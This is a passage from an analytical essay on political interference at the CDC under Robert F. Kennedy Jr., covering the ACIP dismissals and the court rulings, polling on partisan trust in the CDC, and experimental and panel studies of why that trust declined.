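In June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 of the vaccine advisers on ACIP. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026) in The Defender, which belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group he once led. He also said a new committee would restore public confidence. The department's more practical reason was that Trump could not otherwise have appointed a majority before 2028. Members' overlapping terms normally slow any administration's control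 of the committee, and dismissing them all in a day removed that obstacle.

Critics replied that members already had to declare their financial interests and abstain from votes that affected those interests. A conflict of interest is a reason to remove the member who has it, and Kennedy did not identify a conflict for each of the 17. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri defends the dismissals on different grounds, arguing that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety. That would be a better reason to replace a whole committee if it were true, but ACIP's 2021 vote against boosters for workers at risk of exposure is evidence against it.

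Susan Monarez lasted 29 days as CDC director. She had clashed with Kennedy over vaccine policy and his efforts to oust senior officials, according to *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC’s first official director in a year* (Owermohle and Dillinger, 2026). Monarez told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve ACIP's recommendations in advance and dismiss scientists without cause. Kennedy denied asking for advance approval and said she had admitted to being untrustworthy.

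If Monarez's account is accurate, this was political control, because a director who promises to approve advice before seeing it can no longer check the evidence. Kennedy also defended his changes by pointing to the CDC's record in the pandemic, telling senators that the people who had put masks on children and closed schools would be leaving. Whatever the merits of that complaint, it was no reason to dismiss Monarez, who joined the CDC only in 2025.

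Several senior officials resigned when she was dismissed, including Demetre Daskalakis, who held the post that Nancy Messonnier had held in 2020. He wrote that he could not serve where the CDC produced policies that did not reflect scientific reality, so the reason for his departure is clearer than for most of the local ones. NPR's *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC director, filling a leadership vacuum* (2026) reports that the agency has lost thousands of employees during Trump's second term. That total includes both layoffs and resignations, so it measures lost capacity better than political control.

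### Appointments and the vaccine schedule

Kennedy had to fill the vacancies left by dismissals before ACIP could vote for different advice. His appointees downgraded the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines. At the CDC, he installed his deputy, Jim O'Neill, as acting director. Owermohle and Dillinger report that O'Neill rarely visited the Atlanta headquarters, and that Kennedy tried to move much of the decision-making to the department's political leaders in Washington.

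On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccinations it recommended for all children from 16 to 10, by the count in Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026). The administration said the United States had been recommending more than comparable countries and that a shorter list would help restore trust. Critics replied that countries have different diseases and health systems. Your Local Epidemiologist, a newsletter that supported a legal challenge to the changes, objected in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (2026) that they were not based on new evidence and that the department had bypassed even Kennedy's own ACIP.

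The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had brought that challenge in 2025. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and every vote the new committee had taken. Your Local Epidemiologist summarizes his three grounds:

- Several federal laws tie insurance coverage and other benefits to ACIP's recommendations, so the department could not change the schedule without consulting the committee.
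- The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a fair balance of members, and only about six of the 15 had meaningful expertise in vaccines.
- The government had not explained why it abandoned its usual process, except by citing a presidential memo.

McPherson reported in *A Federal Judge Just Blocked All Of RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Changes* that a health department spokesman said he expected a higher court to overturn the ruling and accused Murphy of trying to keep the administration from governing. Malone and Malone (2026) make a more substantial argument in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*. They point out that Biden's environmental agency removed the members of two scientific committees in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge to the new panels. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees to ACIP, but the precedent is fair. It supports a new administration's power to replace advisers, though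 it does not show that Kennedy's replacements were qualified.

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. At the hearing on October 6, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained his legal authority to block the appointees. He also asked whom a committee meeting would hurt, according to Malone and Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*. Barron is an Obama appointee, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain his doubts. The appeal was still pending in late October, according to The Defender.

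Murphy's order blocked the replacements but did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed. ACIP last met in December 2025 and no longer has enough members to act. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that any new appointments would probably end up back in court. Experts cited in *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, UA.News' summary of a Guardian report, say nothing prevents Kennedy from choosing members by the proper procedure. The CDC began asking for nominations in October.

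So the appointments have had little lasting legal effect, while the dismissals have left the CDC without vaccine advice. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Most private insurers don't have to cover a vaccine without charge until some time after ACIP recommends it. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026), a recommendation in January 2027 might not bind many plans until January 2029. During the 2026 measles outbreaks, experts said a working committee could have considered earlier second doses in affected areas, according to UA.News' *Three measles-related deaths reported in the US*.

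The administration has also tried to get around the court's order. In August, Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that Kennedy was seeking members the same week for a different body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had last met in 2024. Neither step brings the benefits that federal law ties to ACIP's recommendations. About 30 states, counting Washington, DC, had said they would not follow the CDC's revised childhood vaccine advice, according to Mediafax's *Modificările programului de vaccinare din SUA au fost blocate de instanță*.

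### Withheld findings and the Senate's leverage

Withholding a finding attracts less notice than dismissing a director. Jay Bhattacharya, who already ran the National Institutes of Health, became acting head of the CDC in February 2026. Under him the agency reportedly blocked publication of a COVID-19 vaccine study. A director may properly reject a study with poor methods, provided he would have raised the same objection to the opposite result. Publishing the study alongside Bhattacharya's criticism would have let other scientists judge.

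Your Local Epidemiologist also alleges that the CDC's scientists could not present their own data to the new ACIP. The newsletter had criticized the committee, so its claim needs confirmation from records or witnesses. If it is true, members voted without hearing from the people who knew the data best. Murphy's order restored the earlier vaccine advice, but it covered appointments, votes and the schedule, so it did nothing to release a blocked study.

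The Senate had slightly more success with a page on the CDC's website. From November 2025, the page claimed that studies had not ruled out a link between childhood vaccines and autism, although decades of research had found none. As with the church guidance in 2020, a political claim appeared under the CDC's name. Bill Cassidy, the Republican doctor who chairs the Senate health committee, pressed the department about the page while considering Erica Schwartz, Trump's nominee for CDC director. The department changed the page before the committee voted. But according to an NBC News report reposted by Ubiratã Online, *New CDC director is confirmed, with Senate backing Dr. Erica Schwartz* (2026), it left the original claim in place and added a sentence saying that scientists had not identified autism's root causes.

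The Senate confirmed Schwartz on August 5, 2026, by 51 to 44. She had a long record of running vaccination programs. She told senators that vaccines were safe and effective but avoided saying whether she supported Kennedy's changes. Cassidy was confident that she would resist pressure. Bernie Sanders, the committee's senior opposition member, praised her credentials but doubted that she would stand up to Kennedy.

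This kind of bargaining works only when there is a nominee to confirm. The CDC had gone nearly a year without a confirmed director, and the administration had missed by a month the legal deadline for nominating one. The FDA has had only acting heads since May 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's opinion column *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is presiding over a public health disaster* (2026) recounts that after the White House withdrew its nominee in November, Cassidy warned that a series of acting commissioners might have less independence than a confirmed one. At the end of that month the administration chose Sara Brenner, a senior counselor to Kennedy, as the next acting commissioner. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that in April 2025, while serving at the FDA, she told its vaccine officials to delay a decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine.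 The FDA approved the vaccine the following month, with restrictions and follow-up requirements it had not previously imposed.

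## Opinion polls: how trust in the CDC fell and changed parties

The longest record of American opinion of the CDC comes from the polling company Gallup, which has asked in twelve surveys since 2003 whether the agency is doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job. According to Gallup (2024), 60 percent chose excellent or good in 2013, 50 percent in November 2014, 66 percent in 2017 and 64 percent in April 2019. The share had fallen to 40 percent by September 2021 and stayed at 40 or 41 percent through 2024. Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, reports that it then dropped to 31 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in September 2026. In that last poll, 44 percent rated the agency's work poor, up from 12 percent in 2019.

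The CDC lost public standing in two steps, one during the pandemic and one after 2024. Gallup's polls don't show exactly when the first step occurred, because Gallup took no reading between April 2019 and September 2021. That period includes both the White House's interference in 2020 and the disputes of Biden's first months. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and colleagues, 2025) reports four surveys from those years. Between February 2020 and June 2022, confidence fell in every body the surveys covered, most notably the CDC, where it dropped by 26 percent. Confidence rose slightly by 2024 but did not return to its earlier level. These results place the loss after the start of the pandemic, but the period still covers both the Trump and Biden administrations.

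### Why opinion recovered after Ebola

The dip to 50 percent in 2014 came during an Ebola outbreak in which a handful of people fell ill in the United States. Ratings of the eight other agencies Gallup asked about in both 2013 and 2014 held steady or improved, so people were probably judging how the CDC had handled Ebola.

Most people continued to believe the agency. Kowitt, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Awareness and trust of the FDA and CDC*, analyzed telephone interviews with 5,014 adults between September 2014 and June 2015. Among those who had heard of the CDC, 65 percent said it gave the public trustworthy information, even though the researchers counted "don't know" as a no. They also cite a 2015 Pew poll in which 71 percent of Americans viewed the agency favorably. Obama was still president, so the recovery does not seem to have depended on Republicans viewing the agency more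 favorably once Trump controlled it.

The CDC's rating was still 40 percent in September 2024, when hardly anyone was living under a pandemic rule. The rating may have recovered quickly after Ebola because that outbreak ended before most Americans had to do anything about it, while COVID-19 changed daily life for years. But this difference does not explain why the rating stayed low after most COVID-19 rules had ended.

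The CDC's rating had not returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2024, almost entirely because fewer Republicans rated it well. Counting independents who lean toward a party, 65 percent of Democrats rated the CDC well that year, but only 19 percent of Republicans did. If 70 percent of Republicans had rated it well, as in 2019, the total would have been in the high sixties, about where it was before the pandemic. The earlier dip around the Ebola outbreak may also have been partly partisan, but if so, that effect had disappeared by 2019, when Republicans rated the CDC somewhat higher than Democrats did.

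### How the parties changed places

Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) breaks down the first fall by party, this time counting people who lean toward a party as independents. Between 2019 and 2021, the CDC's positive rating fell from 71 to 14 percent among Republicans and from 64 to 36 percent among independents, but rose from 61 to 72 percent among Democrats. These changes average to a fall of about 25 points, close to the 24-point fall in the overall rating.

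Some of this happens whenever the presidency changes parties, because people rate government agencies higher when their own party runs them. Republicans' ratings fell for all 13 agencies that Gallup asked about in both years, by 25 points on average. Their rating of the CDC fell by 57 points, so Biden's arrival probably accounts for less than half of that drop. Independents' ratings also suggest that the change of president wasn't the only cause. Independents have no party to win or lose the White House, yet their rating of the CDC fell by 28 points, twice their average drop for the 13 agencies.

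The second fall turned a 46-point Democratic lead in positive ratings of the CDC in 2024 into a 12-point Republican lead in 2026. Over those two years, the share of Republicans who rated the agency positively rose from 19 percent to 32 percent. Among Democrats, the share fell from 65 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. Adkins again counts people who lean toward a party with that party.

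When Trump returned to office, opinion of the CDC rose 13 points among Republicans and fell 45 points among Democrats. Gallup's total fell 14 points, close to the 16-point drop these changes would produce if the parties were equal in size. If the parties had simply swapped opinions, the total would have barely changed.

Republicans did not return to their old opinion either. Trump was president and his appointees ran the CDC in both 2019 and 2026, but the agency's rating among Republicans was 38 points lower in 2026. Among Democrats, who had mostly approved of the CDC during Trump's first term, it was about 40 points lower. The administration had said that its changes to vaccine policy would help restore confidence. Confidence did not return, though polls cannot prove that the changes caused the fall.

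Gallup asked about 600 people the CDC question in 2026, so each party's figure comes from at most about 300 people. By a rough calculation, each party's figure has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the Republicans' 12-point lead is only just larger than chance could produce. Chance could explain the drop in the total from 31 to 26 percent, but not the 45-point fall among Democrats.

Gallup also draws a new sample each time. People who turned against the CDC in 2020 might have started calling themselves Republicans as a result, which would lower the Republican rating even if no lifelong Republican changed their mind. Party switching is unlikely to explain the whole 57-point fall, but only a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show how much it contributed.

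### What other pollsters found

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health has asked a different question, whether people trust the CDC's health recommendations. *One Year In* (2026), by the school and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that trust stayed between 74 and 78 percent from February 2022 to March 2025, then fell to 50 percent in a poll of 2,205 adults in the spring of 2026. Gallup's series was also flat before it fell. Kennedy had been in office for only about a month when Harvard found 77 percent trust, so most of the second fall came after he had begun to make changes.

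Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026) covers a third question, whether people view the CDC favorably or unfavorably. The sample was larger, at 5,062 adults, and the fall was smaller. In the table, Gallup and Pew count independents who lean toward a party as part of that party, while the Harvard poll reports independents separately.

| Poll | Question | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
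|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Adkins, 2024 to 2026 | Is the CDC doing an excellent or good job? | 40% to 26% | 19% to 32% | 65% to 20% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, 2025 to 2026 | Do you trust its health recommendations? | 77% to 50% | 63% to 67% | 92% to 34% |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 to 2026 | Is your view of it favorable? | 55% to 47% | 33% to 41% | 78% to 54% |

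The levels differ mainly because the pollsters classify middling answers differently. Gallup's headline figure excludes people who say the CDC does an "only fair" job, while Harvard's includes people who trust its advice "somewhat". In 2024, 40 percent of Gallup's respondents chose excellent or good and 27 percent chose "only fair". Together they make up 67 percent, which is much closer to Harvard's figure.

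The questions also measure different judgments. Someone might think the CDC ran its test program badly and still follow its advice on food poisoning. Gallup's 40 percent is therefore not the share of Americans who trusted the CDC in 2024, and Harvard's 77 percent does not prove that the pandemic did the agency no harm.

Harvard's total also doesn't show how much strong trust fell. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who trusted the CDC's advice "a great deal" fell from 38 to 12 percent, while the share who trusted it "somewhat" barely changed, from 39 to 38 percent. Many people probably moved from strong to mild trust, while others moved from mild trust to little or none.

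The polls differ on whether the party gap has reversed. By 2026, Gallup and Harvard both found Republicans more positive about the CDC, but Pew still found Democrats more positive by 13 points, and its sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that many Democrats still like the CDC as an institution but think poorly of what it is doing now. Pew's respondents seem to separate the agency from the people who run it, since 54 percent of Democrats viewed the CDC favorably but only 37 percent had a favorable view of Kennedy's department, which includes the CDC. So the parties have changed places on the CDC's performance and advice, and have moved much closer together in their general view of it.

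*Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that in January 2026, the month the CDC cut its childhood vaccine schedule, 56 percent of adults had little or no confidence in federal health agencies to make recommendations about that schedule. The question covered the FDA as well as the CDC, but the result is close to the 50 percent who told Harvard two months later that they did not trust the CDC's advice.

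### Agencies with and without a pandemic role

Americans have become less trusting of government in general, so the CDC might have lost ground even without a pandemic. Ratings of other agencies give a rough estimate of how much. Gallup asked about 11 agencies besides the CDC and FDA in both 2019 and 2021, and their positive ratings fell by an average of 10 points, while the CDC's fell by 24. On that comparison, the general decline accounts for about 10 points of the CDC's loss, and something particular to the CDC accounts for the other 14.

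This estimate is approximate because the other agencies had their own problems. Gallup mentions mail delays at the Postal Service and the CIA's assessment of how quickly the Taliban would take Afghanistan. The average also covers a wide range, from no change at NASA to a 19-point fall at the CIA. And if the pandemic made people view government as a whole less favorably, some of those 10 points are also due to COVID-19.

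The FDA makes a closer comparison, since it was in the news for much of the pandemic. Its rating fell by only four points between 2019 and 2021, from 44 to 40 percent, partly because a jump among Democrats, from 37 to 62 percent, offset losses elsewhere. In 2024, excluding independents who lean toward a party, 49 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans rated it well, a 26-point gap that was half the size of the CDC's.

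One possible reason is that the FDA decides what companies may sell, while the CDC advised people on how to live. The FDA was also less popular at the start, so its rating had less room to fall. Its decline since then has causes besides COVID-19. The FDA oversees most of the country's food. According to dpa-AFX's *Americans' Confidence In Food Safety Drops To New Low* (2026), the share of Americans confident that the federal government can keep food safe fell from 68 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2026, after a parasite outbreak that sickened more than 12,000 people. The FDA's own job rating had fallen to 25 percent by then, one point below the CDC's.

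State and local health departments kept more of the public's trust than the CDC did. *Trust and 2024 Public Priorities for the CDC and State Health Departments* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2024) found that in November 2023, 75 percent of adults trusted the CDC's recommendations at least somewhat and 79 percent trusted their state department's. By spring 2026 the gap was much wider, as trust had fallen to 50 percent for the CDC, 66 percent for state departments and 70 percent for local ones. Melchinger and colleagues found that confidence in local departments had risen by 19 percent between 2022 and 2024.

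This is a little surprising, because state and local officials had issued most of the orders that closed businesses and required masks. If people had blamed whoever imposed the restrictions, state and local health departments should have lost the most trust. But the national figure for "your state health department" combines fifty departments, many of which answer to a governor most of the state's voters chose. A conservative in Florida and a liberal in California may each trust their own department and dislike the other's, but the CDC has to serve both of them.

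Ratings of many agencies fell after Trump returned to office. According to Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025), the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief, fell by 20 points between 2024 and 2025, compared with nine for the CDC and seven for the Environmental Protection Agency. *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Defense, State and Justice Departments reached new lows in 2026. Dislike of the administration or general discontent could therefore explain part of the CDC's second fall. Marketplace's *Why trust in the federal government is down in the dumps* (2026) offers some evidence that the discontent is with leaders more than staff. In a survey by the Partnership for Public Service, only 27 percent of the public trusted the federal government, but positive views of civil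 servants had risen by 10 points in a year.

The FBI is an example of an ordinary exchange of support between the parties. In Pew's polls, its favorable share rose by 25 points among Republicans between 2024 and 2026 and fell by 28 among Democrats, so the total fell by only three. Over the same period, the CDC gained eight points among Republicans and lost 24 among Democrats. It lost nearly as much support as the FBI among Democrats, now the opposition, but gained far less among Republicans, the governing party. The pandemic is a likely reason, since Republicans remember the CDC as the agency of masks and school closures, although Pew did not ask them why.

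Partisan division does not reach every technical agency. Like the CDC, the National Weather Service issues warnings that people may have to make sacrifices to follow, yet 70 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats view it favorably. Its forecasts do not usually require anyone to choose between values, and people can check them against the next day's weather. Either feature might explain why both parties view the agency favorably, but a poll cannot show which one does.

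### What people object to

In the 2026 Harvard poll, 55 percent of people disapproved of what federal health agencies had done in the past year. Sixty-eight percent agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on recommendations, 66 percent that leaders had the wrong priorities, and 61 percent that cuts to programs had gone too far. At least 13 percent of the public therefore agreed with the complaint about personal beliefs without disapproving of the agencies' actions.

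The complaint about personal beliefs is close to a complaint of political control, because it concerns officials substituting their own views for the evidence. But people were responding to statements the pollsters had written, and those who agreed with a statement might not have given it as their reason for distrust. The answers also concern the new leadership, so they don't explain why Republicans lost trust in the CDC in 2020 or 2021.

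Evidence about that earlier distrust is less direct. In 2023, SteelFisher and colleagues asked people which of 11 health issues should be a top priority for the CDC. Controlling COVID-19 was a top priority for 79 percent of those who trusted the agency a great deal and 15 percent of those who did not trust it at all. For other infectious diseases, the figures were 86 and 41 percent. The differences were similarly wide for gun injuries and racial disparities in health.

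On other subjects the two groups nearly agreed. Preventing opioid and other addictions was a top priority for 74 percent of the most trusting and 70 percent of the least trusting. Preventing chronic diseases such as cancer was a top priority for 85 percent and 71 percent, respectively. The least trusting group had only 100 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it is clear enough that people who had lost all trust in the CDC still wanted it to do much of its ordinary work. They objected to its handling of epidemics and to its work on subjects where the parties already disagreed.

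Distrust of the CDC also did not spread to everything it recommended. The share of Americans who called childhood vaccines very safe rose from 54 percent in 2019 to 70 percent in 2022, when only 41 percent thought the CDC was doing a good job. It has since fallen to 57 percent. In 2026, 77 percent of adults, including majorities in both parties, still said parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school.

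People's explanations of why they distrust an agency are weak evidence of the cause. A Republican who stopped trusting the CDC in 2020 might sincerely blame its changing advice on masks, even though he noticed the change because he heard Trump complain about it. A Democrat who now objects to Kennedy's influence may know little about any particular recommendation and be relying on people she trusts. Even if both answered honestly, a pollster could not tell whether they were reacting to the agency's conduct or to an elite cue, a signal from a prominent figure about what to think of it.

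## Experiments and panel studies: what lowered trust and what distrust did

Closely spaced surveys, panel studies and randomized experiments are better evidence than ordinary polls of why people turned against the CDC. On this evidence, cues from political elites are the most likely main cause of Republicans' loss of trust in 2020, though some of the national decline came too early for Trump's open attacks to explain it.

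### Who lost trust in 2020, and when

The best-timed evidence comes from New Hampshire. In *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline of Trust in Science Agencies*, Hamilton and Safford (2021) analyzed online surveys of 650 to 1,155 residents each, from March, April and July 2020. In March, 74 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of Democrats said they trusted science agencies such as the CDC for information about the coronavirus. By late July, trust had fallen to 25 percent among Republicans and risen slightly, to 89 percent, among Democrats, widening the party gap from 10 points to 64.

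Trump's statements about the CDC changed over the same period. In late February he tweeted that it was "doing a great job". In March he began to criticize the agency for failures he blamed on Obama, and Republican trust was a little lower in the April survey. On April 22 he claimed that CNN had misquoted Redfield, who had warned of a worse second wave in winter. On July 8, about a week before the last survey, he attacked the school guidelines and shared a game show host's message accusing the CDC of lying. Hamilton and Safford conclude that elite cues, amplified by conservative media, probably caused the decline, because trust fell steeply and only among Republicans.

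Agency error explains this pattern less well. The CDC's faulty test and its reversal on masks came before the April survey, but most of the Republican decline came after it. Democrats and independents experienced the same mistakes and did not lose trust.

It is harder to rule out that Republicans turned against the CDC because they disliked the restrictions. Arguments about closing businesses and schools grew over the same months, and someone who cared most about keeping a shop open could have turned against the agency without hearing from Trump. Trump may even have been following his supporters. In July, only 19 percent of people who approved of Trump and 22 percent of frequent Fox News viewers trusted the agencies, but we would expect low figures whether Republicans were following Trump or reacting to the restrictions.

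In New Hampshire, the gap between the parties was widest among people with no education beyond high school, which fits the elite-cue explanation badly. Well-educated people tend to follow politics more closely and so hear more from politicians, which may be why the parties usually differ most among them on subjects like climate change. Trump's tweets and the television coverage of them may have reached everyone, but that is a guess.

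The size of the decline also depends on the starting point. Trust fell 49 points from March 2020, but 32 points from the 2016 Zika epidemic, when 57 percent of New Hampshire Republicans trusted the same agencies for information about Zika. Trust in March 2020 was unusually high, perhaps because people rally behind institutions early in a crisis and because Trump had just been praising the CDC.

New Hampshire is also one small state, and only about 400 Republicans took part in July. Some people answered more than one survey, and Hamilton and Safford could not follow them individually, but counting each person only once did not change the result. National polls also showed a large fall, though a less sudden one. According to KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*, the share of Republicans who trusted the CDC fell from 90 percent in March 2020 to 40 percent in September 2023.

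Melchinger and colleagues found that the share of adults nationwide with high confidence in the CDC fell from 82 percent in February 2020 to 68 percent in May, more than half of the total decline they recorded by June 2022. By May, people knew about the testing failure and many were living with closures, but Trump had not yet openly attacked the agency. Some of the early loss therefore probably came from the agency's mistakes or the hardship of that spring.

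Pollard and Davis (2022), in *Decline in Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, surveyed the same people twice between May and October 2020, using a panel run by RAND, a research organization. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trust in CDC takes hit during pandemic, Rand survey finds* reports that average trust fell from 7.6 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale and that 1,892 people answered the second survey. Trust fell significantly among white and Hispanic respondents but not among Black respondents. The attack on the school guidelines, the dispute over testing advice and a summer wave of infections all happened during these months, so two surveys cannot show which mattered most.

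### Following the same people

Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2021), in *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy*, surveyed the same people in six monthly waves from March to August 2020 and classified them by the party they named in the first wave. This avoided the problem of party switching, which complicates Gallup's results. They asked about vaccines rather than the CDC, so they measured a likely consequence of distrust more than distrust itself.

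Republicans' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine started at 4.6 on a seven-point scale and fell by about 0.09 points a month, or nearly half a point over the study. Democrats' intention started at 5.4 and did not change significantly. Republicans also became less willing to get a flu shot. The researchers had expected a worsening epidemic to make people keener on a COVID-19 vaccine. None was available yet, so neither side effects nor a mandate could have caused the split.

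General disillusionment with government does not explain it either, since trust in the federal government fell at about the same rate in both parties. Fridman and colleagues make no causal claim, but they suggest that Democrats and Republicans were hearing different things from their media and friends. They also found that only Democrats came to see the virus as more threatening. They recruited their sample on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks, and 62 percent of it leaned Democratic. Of the 1,018 people who began, between 608 and 762 answered each later wave, though dropout did not differ noticeably by party.

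People might also have judged the authorities by how badly the epidemic was going, and survey results from England give this some support. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* reports that 28 percent of people trusted the government to control the virus around New Year 2021, when cases were highest, and 44 percent did in late March, when cases were lowest. But ministers were also starting to lift restrictions by then, and gratitude for that may have raised trust.

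American evidence on this point is mixed. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* (Aassve, Capezzone and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey that questioned nearly 1,000 people three times in 2020. Trust in the federal government fell, mainly among Republicans, by between an eighth and a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), depending on how the researchers adjusted for exposure to the virus. Trust did not fall faster in counties with more deaths. If anything, it fell slightly more slowly there.

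In the third survey wave, shortly before the election, Aassve and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read good or bad news about the country's health and economy. Although Trump led the federal government, his voters trusted it less after reading the bad news, so they were not simply repeating what he told them. News about the epidemic may have affected them more than its severity where they lived.

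Trust in the CDC stayed roughly level for most of 2021, both overall and within each party, apart from a slight rise among Democrats. *COVID-19 Vaccination Status, Attitudes, and Values among US Adults in September 2021* (Dudley, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) compared national surveys from December 2020 and from late August to early September 2021, using the same 14 questions about the agency.

The second survey came after the school guidance, the mask reversals and the booster announcement. If those episodes had made many people distrust the CDC, trust should have fallen between the two surveys. Republicans had probably lost most of their trust already. But comparing two dates cannot rule out that the CDC's conduct in 2021 prevented trust from recovering.

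### Experiments on who delivers the message

In *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes*, Viskupič and Wiltse (2024) tested whether the CDC's name still influenced people in South Dakota, a conservative state whose governor had criticized federal health officials. In March 2023 they invited 14,500 randomly chosen registered voters to take an online survey, and 747 responded.

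The researchers randomly assigned these people to read one of two versions of a short message about the safety and effectiveness of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for children. The versions differed only in the source they named, which was either the CDC or the South Dakota Department of Health. Everyone then rated their support for requiring the vaccine for schoolchildren, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Because assignment was random, the two groups differed only by chance in age, party and opinion of vaccines, so a gap in support too large to be chance must come from the named source.

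| Group | Average support after the CDC's message | Average support after the state department's message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.29 | 4.00 | +0.29 |
| Republicans | 4.24 | 3.57 | +0.67 |
| Independents | 4.20 | 3.97 | +0.23 |
| Democrats | 4.70 | 4.79 | −0.09 |

If the name made no difference, an overall gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Viskupič and Wiltse also estimated the probability that people would strongly support the requirement at 69 percent after the CDC's message and 55 percent after the state's. The difference among Republicans is much harder to attribute to chance. The differences among independents and Democrats are small enough to be due to chance, and most Democrats supported the requirement so strongly that no message could have raised their support much.

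The same participants rated the CDC less warmly than the state department, at 54 versus 61 on a 0-to-100 scale. Viskupič and Wiltse infer that much of Republicans' hostility to the CDC is "performative". A simpler explanation is that people distrusted the agency on COVID-19 but still respected it on measles. This would fit the polls, in which confidence in childhood vaccines stayed high after the CDC's rating fell.

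No participant read the message without an agency's name on it, though, so the CDC's name might have raised support or the state health department's might have lowered it. Only one in twenty invited voters responded, and they were older than the state's voters overall. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among participants, but people who dislike all health officials probably ignored the invitation letter. The experiment also took place two years before Kennedy took office, and Republicans and Democrats may now react differently to the CDC's name.

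*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) tested how politics affects a vaccine's appeal by describing hypothetical vaccines to 1,971 adults before any real one was available. People's choices depended on medical features, such as effectiveness and side effects, but also on the vaccine's national origin, the FDA's approval process and who endorsed it. This gives some support to Stephen Hahn's fear in 2020 that tampering with the FDA's vaccine standards would affect whether people accepted the vaccine.

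These experiments usually vary many features at once. In *Assessing WHO's influence*, participants evaluated five pairs of hypothetical vaccines. One vaccine might be 70 percent effective, come from Germany and have the CDC's endorsement, while the other was 90 percent effective, came from China and had no endorsement. Because the researchers set each feature at random, they could estimate how much an endorsement mattered separately from how well the vaccine worked.

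*The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19* reports null findings from an experiment two months into the crisis. It attributes them to polarization, arguing that health experts were already at a grave disadvantage in shaping people's behavior. Polarization may be the reason, but a few lines of text on a screen might also have been too weak to change behavior.

A scientific body can lose trust by taking sides. Trump's attacks on scientists led several leading journals to condemn him in 2020, and *Nature* endorsed Biden. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told randomly chosen participants about that endorsement. This greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, and they requested far fewer of its articles on vaccine effectiveness when offered them. It also lowered their trust in scientists in general.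 Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and hardly anyone changed their view of either candidate.

Zhang's experiment is especially useful because it measured people's behavior as well as their stated opinions. The journal had an understandable reason to respond to attacks on science, but its endorsement seems to have driven away readers among the people it most needed to reach, with little effect on their view of the candidates. The result suggests how a technical body's reply to a partisan attack could make the attack more convincing, although a journal is not a government agency and the CDC never endorsed a candidate.

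No participants in these experiments were told that a politician had rewritten an agency's advice. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much trust an agency loses when the public learns of political control. Learning that is different from learning that a politician or a journal has endorsed something.

A single treatment also cannot reproduce years of conflict. In October 2020, *Endorsements vs. information* asked people how likely they were to take a vaccine with fast-track approval. Depending on the group, the endorser was Trump, Fauci, both, or someone less political, such as the person's own doctor. A control group saw no endorsement, but nearly everyone in it had already been hearing about Trump and Fauci for months, so the experiment could only measure the effect of one more mention. A second version in 2021 had to change the question because vaccines were already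 in use, and it added Biden and Obama as endorsers.

In ordinary life, people hear a message many times and from people they know, but they can also ignore it, whereas a survey participant has to read it. Experiments may therefore understate or overstate the effect the same message had in 2020. They are better evidence that a kind of message can change trust than of how much trust the CDC lost because of it.

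### Vaccination and deaths

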